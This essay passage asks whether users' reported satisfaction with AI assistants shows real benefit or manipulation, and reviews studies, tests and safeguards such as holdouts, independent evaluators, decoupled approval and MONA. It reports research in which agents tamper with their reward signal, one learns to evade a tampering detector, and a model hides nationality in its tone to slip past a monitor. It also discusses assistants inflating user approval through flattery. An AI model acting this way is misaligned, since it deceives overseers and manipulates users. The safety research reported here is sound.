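
Philosophers of autonomy ask when a person's desires are really her own. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, a desire is her own if she identifies with it, meaning roughly that she wants to be moved by it. The manager meets this condition, since she wants to delegate and is pleased that she does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a standard objection, that whatever shaped the desire may also have shaped her approval of it. Checking that approval against a higher-level approval raises the same question.

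In the 1990s, John Christman and Alfred Mele developed *historical* accounts, which focus on how she came to have the desire. Christman asks whether she would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it, provided that nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. If she compared the assistant's suggestions with her own for three months and noticed that its suggestions worked out better, she would hardly object. If it told her every evening how wise she was to let go, and retold her earlier decisions as blunders, she might well object once she saw the pattern. So two identical survey answers can deserve different treatment. The test's weakness is that someone has to decide which influences impair reflection, and a friend's steady encouragement can look a lot like the assistant's.

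*Adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get, can arise without a manipulator. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If the manager's friends have stopped offering advice because she stopped asking, and she is out of practice at deciding, her gladness may be a way of accepting the only option left. One could ask whether she would still want to delegate if deciding for herself became easy again. But everyone adapts to limits, and a person who gives up at 50 on becoming a concert pianist isn't necessarily deceived. Adaptation is a reason to find out why the alternatives disappeared, but it doesn't settle whether her endorsement counts.

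L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices, such as having a child, that a person can't fully evaluate beforehand because they show her something new and change what she cares about. In March the manager had never lived with her decisions delegated, and in June she judges that life by values it helped give her. Paul suggests that people can choose such a life to discover what it is like and who they will become. So it matters whether the manager chose to find out or drifted into delegating one question at a time.

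Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves together. Suppose a user's March self values a life of delegating to an assistant at −4 and her June self values it at +6. With equal weights the average is +1, which favors delegating, but with weights of 0.7 on March and 0.3 on June it is −1. If the assistant then raised her June value from +6 to +12, the second average would rise to +0.8. Compared with a June survey, which counts only her June self, averaging reduces what the assistant gains by changing her. It doesn't eliminate that gain unless the weights also depend on how each self's values arose.

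For interpreting a survey, the historical accounts are the most useful, because calling an endorsement manipulated is a claim about how it came about.

### Reported and measured benefit

People also misjudge assistants that were not trained to win their endorsement. Researchers need to know how large this error is before they can attribute a user's favorable answer to manipulation.

The best-known example comes from METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether each task allowed AI. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about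 119 with it, while the developers' estimate implied 80. (They were estimating speed in retrospect, which is narrower than saying whether they were glad to have used AI.)

The slowdown is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyzed the data with a method suited to small samples and got a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower. Belief and measurement still differ, because even the favorable end of that interval falls far short of a 20% saving.

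METR estimated that by late 2025 AI cut task time by 18% among developers who returned for a second experiment (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% among new recruits. Both estimates are probably too low, because many developers refused to work without AI. A developer who reported saving 20% was therefore probably wrong in early 2025 but may have been about right by the end of the year, and no one could have told the difference from the developer's report alone.

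Personal advice is closer to the manager's case. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 British adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Some discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. People followed more than 60% of even the high-stakes advice.

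The researchers also asked whether the advice had made people feel better. This retrospective question is one of the closest measures of reported endorsement in these experiments. People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't, and their well-being had improved more on standard questionnaires. The control group, who had talked about hobbies, showed the same pattern. In that group, 59.5% said they had followed some advice, and they too felt better than those who hadn't. Average well-being at follow-up did not differ detectably between the advice and control groups, but a company without a control group could reasonably have concluded that its advice worked.

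One explanation is that people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better afterward. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show whether AI advice is better than no conversation. A single session may also be too little to change a broad measure of well-being, and good career advice can take longer than three weeks to help.

Self-reports can also miss real benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterward, and 3.9 points higher a week later, although the later gain was borderline significant. Yet they rated their knowledge no higher than the other students rated theirs.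 When asked how much AI had changed their scores, the students allowed to use it gave an average answer close to the truth. Students who had worked without AI overestimated how much it would have helped them.

The wording of the question matters a lot, even for the same people on the same task, and so does the kind of assistant. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four chatbot designs among 85 participants. People who used the standard chatbot felt they understood a great deal, though they had learned the least. A version that gave guided hints produced the largest gains.

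### Tests that separate the explanations

The manager may say she is glad because she benefited, because she wrongly concluded on her own that she did, or because the assistant shaped her answer. More than one of these can be true, since an assistant can help her a little and persuade her that it helped a lot. The table shows what each explanation predicts when it alone applies.

| Test | She benefited | She is mistaken unaided | The assistant shaped her answer |
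|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize who gets the assistant | Better outcomes than the control group | No better | No better |
| Randomize whether it comments on its past help | Same endorsement either way | Same endorsement either way | Lower endorsement without the comments |
| Compare with forecasts and standards from before use | She meets her earlier standards | She falls short, and her answer stays near her forecast | She falls short, and her answer rises above her forecast |
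| Ask again after disclosing the influence | Her answer holds | Her answer holds | Her answer drops |
| Ask people who know her | They agree with her | They disagree | They disagree |
| Check an objective outcome | Good | Poor | Poor |

A company can find out that a user didn't benefit from an assistant by withholding it from a control group, asking people who know her, or checking an objective outcome, but it can't learn from these methods why she thinks she did. To tell whether she was manipulated or simply mistaken, the company has to vary or disclose the assistant's influence, or at least know what she expected beforehand.

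People without an assistant can't say whether they are glad they relied on it, so a randomized control group needs something to judge, like the hobby conversations in Luettgau and colleagues' study. Where people refuse to go without AI, researchers can assign them to different assistants. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did this with a programming task. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Such a comparison can't show whether either model is better than no AI, and a difference in group averages doesn't show which users benefited.

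Randomizing the assistant's comments on its own past help is easier, because nobody has to give up the help. But it only detects influence that the company can switch off separately from the help. If the assistant shapes a user's judgment through the options it mentions when giving advice, removing the comments will leave that influence in place.

Before she starts using the assistant in March, the manager could write down what she expects from it and what would disappoint her. She might say that she wants to be on better terms with her brother by summer, and that she would hate to find herself asking software about him every night. In June she would judge the results by that note as well as by her current standards. With the note, she would also be less likely to misremember what she used to want.

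But forecasts can be badly wrong. In the 2025 METR trial, outside experts in economics and machine learning expected AI to save 39% and 38% of developers' time, respectively, which was even further off than the developers' own forecast. The developers' later estimate was only four percentage points from their forecast, which suggests that some retrospective answers mostly repeat what people expected. An assistant could exploit this by raising her expectations before she writes the note. And if she has learned something since March, holding her to the note would penalize the assistant for her progress.

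**Asking again after disclosure** is the closest practical version of Christman's question, since it draws the user's attention to the process and lets her object. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tried something similar with 2,012 people who each chose an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% picked one, compared with 22.4% of those using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top.

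Everyone could then keep the book or take a dollar, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. Among people who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

The other six may have liked a book that happened to be sponsored, or the chatbot's enthusiasm may still have been affecting them, so we can't conclude that they endorsed their choice freely. The fall is also an imprecise measure of manipulation. It was just as large among people who had seen the sponsored books labeled from the start. It was still 3.2 points when the chatbot described the books neutrally and only listed the sponsored ones first, which had little effect on what people chose. Some people probably gave up a book they would have enjoyed because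 they were annoyed. People also made these judgments within a single session, about a book worth a dollar or so to most of them.

Before a company could tell a user how its assistant had influenced her, it would have to know this itself, and a disclosure she reads inside the app could also be slanted. A belief that explains away the evidence against it may survive disclosure, as may harms that users can't notice.

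People who know the user can help show whether she has benefited. Her brother can say whether they are getting on better, and her boss can say whether her reports have improved. For gains at work, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers before asking the workers themselves. In METR's own survey of technical workers, seven respondents claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect public results of the work in two of these cases and was confident that both people had overstated the change.

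But other people have their own interests. A friend she used to consult may resent the assistant, while her boss may be delighted with reports that leave her exhausted. They also see only part of her life, and much of what they know about her decisions comes from her, perhaps in words the assistant supplied. Because they disagree with her for many reasons, this test is most useful for finding specific facts she has missed, such as a call she never returned. The test also requires her consent.

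Objective outcomes, such as completion times and test scores, are the hardest for an assistant to influence through persuasion, but they rarely exist for personal decisions. They can also measure the wrong thing. A developer may be glad to work more slowly if the work is less tiring. Students with AI in Contractor and Reyes' experiment enjoyed learning 11% more, which is a benefit even if it never appears in a test score. Results also depend on how the data are summarized. *Counting the Bandages* points out that the same METR data support both "19% slower" and "24% more hours". An objective measure can contradict a user's specific claim, such as that AI saved her time, more easily than it can contradict her statement that she is glad she used it.

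### The objection from paternalism

All these tests let a company discount what a user says about her own life, which should worry people. Whoever decides that her endorsement doesn't count has views about how people should live. A researcher who prizes independence will find delegation suspicious and look for its cause, but may never investigate a user who says she is glad she stopped delegating.

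In the philosophical literature, one important role of autonomy is to protect people from paternalism, so the standard for it must be low enough for most adults to meet. If only people free of all distorting influence counted as autonomous, almost anyone's choices would be open to correction. Some people willingly live under another's authority because of religious faith or moral commitment. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that to deny such a person's autonomy is to imply that "she has no authentic voice" on whether those commitments are valid. A user who lets an assistant choose for her might have equally considered reasons, such as finding small decisions exhausting and preferring to spend the effort on her children.

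The objection is stronger when a company evaluates its own product, because it has an interest in the result. If it is allowed to discount favorable answers as manipulated, it could also discount complaints, for instance by saying that unhappy users haven't yet learned to appreciate the product. It could then keep whichever answers suit it and claim that the selection was scientific.

One reply is that a company can decline to train on an answer without overruling the person who gave it. The manager can still delegate, and her answer is still her view of her life, but the company no longer assumes that it is good evidence of what to build. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because what a company trains on determines which assistant she has next month. The people who petitioned for GPT-4o would have found little comfort in knowing that OpenAI respected their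 opinion.

A stronger reply is that deferring to her answer isn't neutral either. If the assistant helped produce that answer, training on it lets the company's product set the standard by which the company judges it. Refusing to look into how the answer came about doesn't protect her values from outside influence, because the influence has already happened. This reply works only where there is evidence of such influence, and a suspicion that no sensible person would want to live that way isn't evidence.

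Proceduralists, who judge endorsement by how it was formed, add that their tests needn't condemn any particular way of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes their conditions for authentic endorsement as fairly stringent, since they exclude values people endorse under conditions that effectively prevent reflection. To apply such tests fairly, a company would have to use the same ones for a "no" as for a "yes" and choose them before seeing the answers. Even then, deciding what counts as distortion requires some judgment about values. Critics of a purely procedural view think this is unavoidable, and they may be right.

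Several of the tests also rely on the user's own judgment. The March note contains her own standards, and the disclosure test ends with her answering again. Suppose she reads the note and a fair account of how the assistant encouraged her to delegate, hears her brother's doubts, takes a few weeks away from the assistant and still says she is glad. It would then be very hard to justify calling her endorsement manipulated, though an outsider might think she is making a mistake. The company would still have to decide whether to train on her endorsement, since doing so would encourage the assistant to treat other people the same way, including people who would have objected.

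## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Any test a company uses to check endorsement becomes less reliable once the company optimizes for its results. Most safeguards therefore keep some evidence or part of the reward beyond the assistant's influence. The strongest experimental support for these safeguards comes from simulations and toy environments, and nobody appears to have tried any of them on an assistant trained on reported endorsement.

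### Holdout measures

A *holdout measure* is one that a company keeps out of training and release decisions so that it can check the score it is optimizing. The company can hold back questions, people or outcomes. A new question, such as "Have you had to undo anything you did on its advice?", can expose an assistant that has learned to raise scores on one particular wording, but not one that makes people feel good about everything. A separate group of users can show that an apparent gain was luck in the original sample, but the assistant can persuade those users too. Outcomes, such as how many of a project manager's reports her boss sends back, are the hardest to influence, but they are slow to measure and often unavailable.

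A holdout also becomes less reliable as people act on its results. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the holdout because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes. A product team makes the same mistake if it drops the features that did badly on a holdout survey, then uses that survey to evaluate the remaining features.

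The researchers' remedy is an algorithm, Thresholdout, that reveals less about the holdout data. If the training and holdout results agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they disagree, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added, and each such answer uses up part of a fixed budget. In the simulation, this prevented the overfitting.

A company could apply the same idea with pass-or-fail checks. Suppose a holdout gives a badly wrong reading for 1 in 10,000 versions chosen without looking at it. After 11 monthly checks there are 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, possible sequences of results, and the choice of the twelfth version may depend on which one occurred. By Dwork and colleagues' argument, the chance of a wrong reading could then be as high as 2,048 in 10,000, or about 20%. If the company replaces the holdout after its first failure, a twelfth check on the same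 holdout can happen only after 11 passes, and the limit stays at 1 in 10,000. When the company introduces new questions, it can ask them alongside the old ones for a month to keep the results comparable.

This mathematics protects against lucky samples, but it doesn't show whether the assistant has influenced the people surveyed. To detect that influence, the company has to compare the survey results with a held-out measure of benefit. The table shows hypothetical gains in both measures, on the same scale, since the company began optimizing.

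| Quarter | Survey gain | Holdout gain | Gap | Holdout gain per point of survey gain that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.0 | 6.0 | −0.2 |

The gap doubles in the second quarter, but ordinary noise could cause that, since selecting on a noisy score always overstates progress. The warning sign appears in the third quarter, when each point gained on the survey starts to bring less benefit. By the fourth, outcomes for users are getting worse. If the holdout outcome takes three months to measure, the company will learn about the third quarter only after it has shipped the fourth version.

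In the test-writing experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model with the higher measured reward wrote worse code, so a company that relied on that reward would have chosen the wrong model.

### Independent evaluators

An *independent evaluator* judges the user's outcome without having talked to the assistant or taking direction from its developer. Clinicians, for example, can recognize a harm that the user doesn't. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on scoring guides for long conversations. The physicians provide outside expertise, but OpenAI still runs the tests. If the company used the guides as a reward, an assistant could learn to satisfy them without helping anyone.

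Evaluators also need the power to stop a release. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for deception and false claims more to track progress than to block launches. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but they could advise OpenAI without being able to block the launch.

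An outside auditor needs the survey's exact wording, the results for rejected versions, and a random sample of conversations, because a company that picks the sample can leave out the embarrassing ones. Privacy limits this access. The project manager can consent to sharing her conversations, but they also contain her brother's secrets. An evaluator who asks only whether she met her goals needs to see much less. If the evaluator wants to ask her brother, she and her brother should both agree first, because the request itself reveals that she has discussed him with an assistant.

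If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor may lose the next contract by reporting bad news. A separate body could instead assign auditors at random and pay them a fixed fee from money the company had deposited in advance. No published trial appears to have tested this arrangement for AI assistants.

Separate AI models are cheaper and can read far more conversations, but they can share the assistant's blind spots, especially if they learned from similar data. An assistant can also learn to evade them. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in a 3D world that stored each agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks. An agent could push the blocks to give itself a better score. The researchers trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had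 not seen before. When they used the detector to penalize a new agent, that agent eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Farquhar and colleagues had a language model rewrite loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality, but nationality perfectly predicted which decision would be rewarded. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more or less favorably depending on nationality, and the monitor detected almost none of this. The researchers detected it by changing only the nationality in an application and checking whether the decision changed. Evaluators of an assistant could similarly change one fact about a user, such as whether she sounds proud or regretful,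 and compare the replies.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues begin with an assistant that regularly asks whether its user is satisfied and learns to make her easier to satisfy. In their remedy, *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out the first, a supervisor rates the second, and training reinforces the second according to that rating. If the first action inflates the rating, it does so regardless of what the second action is, so on average no action gains an advantage from the inflation.

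Suppose a user would rate a candid reply 6 and a reassuring one 5, but reading a reassuring reply raises her next rating by 2. If she rates the reply she has just read, the reassuring one gets 7 and the candid one gets 6. Now suppose the assistant shows her one reply and asks her to rate another, choosing the kind of each by a separate coin flip. On average, half the ratings of each kind then get the extra 2 points, so the candid reply averages 7 and the reassuring one 6.

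In the apple-collecting task, this largely removed the incentive to tamper.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that the remaining 6% was mostly accidental. But the second row, which does not use decoupling, shows that much of the improvement came from rating each action on its expected long-term value and optimizing one step at a time. In addition, a network with access to the true rewards simulated the approval.

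The proof assumes that tampering changes all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, because an action may raise its own rating in particular. Optimizing for endorsement is risky because replies can change users' standards in this way. If reading reassurance teaches the user to want more of it, for example, it might add 4 points to the ratings of reassuring replies and nothing to those of candid ones. The reassuring reply then averages 7 and the candid one 6, so training favors reassurance even with decoupling.

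The method also works better for immediate approval than for reported endorsement. If the project manager didn't act on a reply, she can still rate it, but she can't say in April whether she is glad she relied on it.

### Myopic training with an overseer's foresight

If a company used MONA, Farquhar and colleagues' myopic training method, an overseer would judge each March reply in March. Training would then not reward the assistant for improving the user's memory of that reply over the following weeks. In their loan task, the model trained with MONA did not use nationality.

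But when the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-making model did with the rewritten application, the new model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. They therefore consider foresight safer than hindsight feedback, including the simulated kind that Liang and colleagues propose. A company could bring the problem back in a less visible way by training the overseer on April survey answers, since the overseer might learn to favor whatever had swayed earlier users.

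An overseer must also predict well enough for the assistant to learn something useful. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in a small grid world where an agent pushes a box into a hole and can cheat by blocking a camera. In the original experiment, agents with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the poor result may be due to too little training rather than a bad overseer.

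Even a good overseer can't stop an assistant from flattering it in a single reply, and the assistant will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognize. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They intended MONA for much more capable systems.

### Preference-shift penalties and limits on user feedback

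A company can also penalize an assistant directly for changing its users. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on past behavior to predict how a recommender would shift people's preferences. They rewarded a new recommender for engagement, giving equal weight to engagement under users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

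| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| As they would have developed under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

These results come from simulated users whose preferences the researchers could observe directly. Training on the learned model of those users gave similar results, but that model overestimated how well the unpenalized recommender served users' initial preferences: its estimate was 1.28, while the actual value was −0.08. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

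The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, which a company would find hard to accept. It could also discourage good changes, such as learning to write better reports, and an assistant could still influence anything the model didn't track. Assistants also have no obvious equivalent of random recommendations to use as a baseline. A company could instead use people randomly assigned to an older assistant, but then any influence the old assistant had would count as normal.

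Limiting the weight on user feedback is simpler. The Meta AI experiment by Han and colleagues is the best evidence for this, since the loss of helpfulness was much smaller at a weight of 0.1 than at 0.3. But even at a low weight, a high enough predicted rating can outweigh a loss of quality unless the rating is also capped. Suppose one reply scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for predicted endorsement, while another scores 1.2 and 2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the second wins by 1.44 to 1.20. If the endorsement score is capped at 1, the first wins by 1.20 to 1.14.

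A cap works only if the other rewards are sound. If the helpfulness score also favors flattery, the assistant can flatter users even without an endorsement reward. Han and colleagues also made sure that their model for predicting hearts barely favored longer or shorter replies, and reply length changed by no more than 2%. This removed one common way to game the reward, but the chatbot still learned to say goodbye too often.

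### Survey answers for monitoring only

The strictest rule is to collect users' answers but never optimize for them. Anthropic comes fairly close with the "How is Claude doing this session?" prompt in its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Data usage* calls the survey a "simple product satisfaction metric" and says responses can't be used to train its models. The prompt records only the rating, although the user may then be asked separately to share the session transcript. An organization can also block other feedback to Anthropic and keep the ratings in its own system.

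The survey measures immediate approval. The rule covers only training, so it still allows the version of Claude Code with the best ratings to be chosen for release. A rule that limited the survey to monitoring would also have to cover release decisions and staff bonuses.

Companies can also write different rules for similar data, or change them. Anthropic may use responses from interviews Claude conducted with users in December 2025 to improve its models. In an earlier version of *Data usage*, Anthropic promised not to train generative models on feedback users submitted about Claude Code, and to keep the feedback transcripts for only 30 days. The current version allows Anthropic to use such feedback to improve its products and to keep the transcripts for five years. A company could make its promises more credible by applying any new rule only to answers it collects afterward.

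OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It didn't say whether it would use the long-term measure for monitoring, release decisions or training.

Recent American laws mostly restrict chatbots' behavior rather than what companies optimize them for. New York's governor signed the most relevant one in October 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Popular AI's *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (2026) reports that the law prohibits 12 behaviors toward minors, including "flattery or sycophancy". Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) adds that the ban also protects users whose age a company hasn't checked, and that violations can cost up to $25,000 each. Brinsa's *New York Told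 Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) points out that the law defines chatbots broadly enough to include general-purpose assistants. Such a law could make flattery expensive, but a company could still train on users' approval and try to filter out the flattery afterward.

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a California law from September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo an independent audit. By that month, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, nine of which take effect in 2027. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies their common themes as disclosure, protection of minors, help in a crisis and false claims of professional credentials. None of these themes covers an adult's answers to an endorsement survey.

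### A protocol for one product

Suppose a company sells adults an assistant with memory, for work and personal advice, and wants to know whether a new version is safe to release. It could recruit 3,000 consenting new users and randomly assign half to the current version and half to the new one for eight weeks. Nothing in the conversations should identify them as participants, since assistants can learn to treat people differently based on slight cues. An outside survey organization would email all participants, including those who had stopped using the product.

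| When | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | All 3,000 users | Name a goal for the next eight weeks and say what would disappoint them |
| Week 1 or week 4 | A random quarter of users each time | "Looking back, was relying on the assistant good for you, bad for you, or neither?" |
| Week 8 | All 3,000 users | The same question, plus one from a rotating set |
| Week 8 | Independent evaluators | Judge whether each user met the goal, without knowing which version she had |
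| Month 6 | 500 users at random | The endorsement question again, for monitoring only |

The evaluators would look for evidence other than the user's opinion, such as comments from her boss or a short call with someone she names, if she and that person both agree. At half an hour per person, this would take about 1,500 hours. Separately, clinicians would read conversations that some participants had agreed to share.

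The survey organization would hold the names, goals and answers, and would pay the evaluators and clinicians a fixed fee from money deposited in advance. The company would learn only whether the version had passed and, if it failed, the totals. After a failure, the organization would also retire that trial's rotating question. The contract would forbid using any of the data for training or staff bonuses.

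Any of these results would stop the release:

- Evaluators can judge fewer than 1,250 of the 1,500 users in either group.
- The 90% confidence interval for the change in goals met extends more than 5 percentage points below zero.
- The share of users who say the assistant was good for them rises by over 5 points more than the share who met their goal.
- A clinician reports a serious harm that the company can't rule out as a result of the new version.

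The 5-point limits are judgment calls. If about half of users meet their goal and evaluators judge 1,250 users per group, a new version that is as good as the old one will pass the second rule about 80% of the time, so the company would sometimes hold back a harmless version. The third rule would stop fewer than 4% of versions that change neither measure, by chance. Eight weeks is a long wait for a company that releases every month, but it is too short to judge how a move to another city turned out.

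Suppose 70% of users endorse the current version and 50% meet their goal, while the new version scores 78% and 49%. A company looking only at endorsement would release the new version. That version would also pass the test on goals, since the interval for the change runs from about −4.3 to +2.3 points. But endorsement rose 8 points while goals met fell 1, and the third rule blocks a release with that 9-point gap. The company could then remove the assistant's comments about its own past help and repeat the trial with new users. If endorsement fell back to 70% and goals met stayed at 49%, the comments would be the likely cause of the rise in endorsement.
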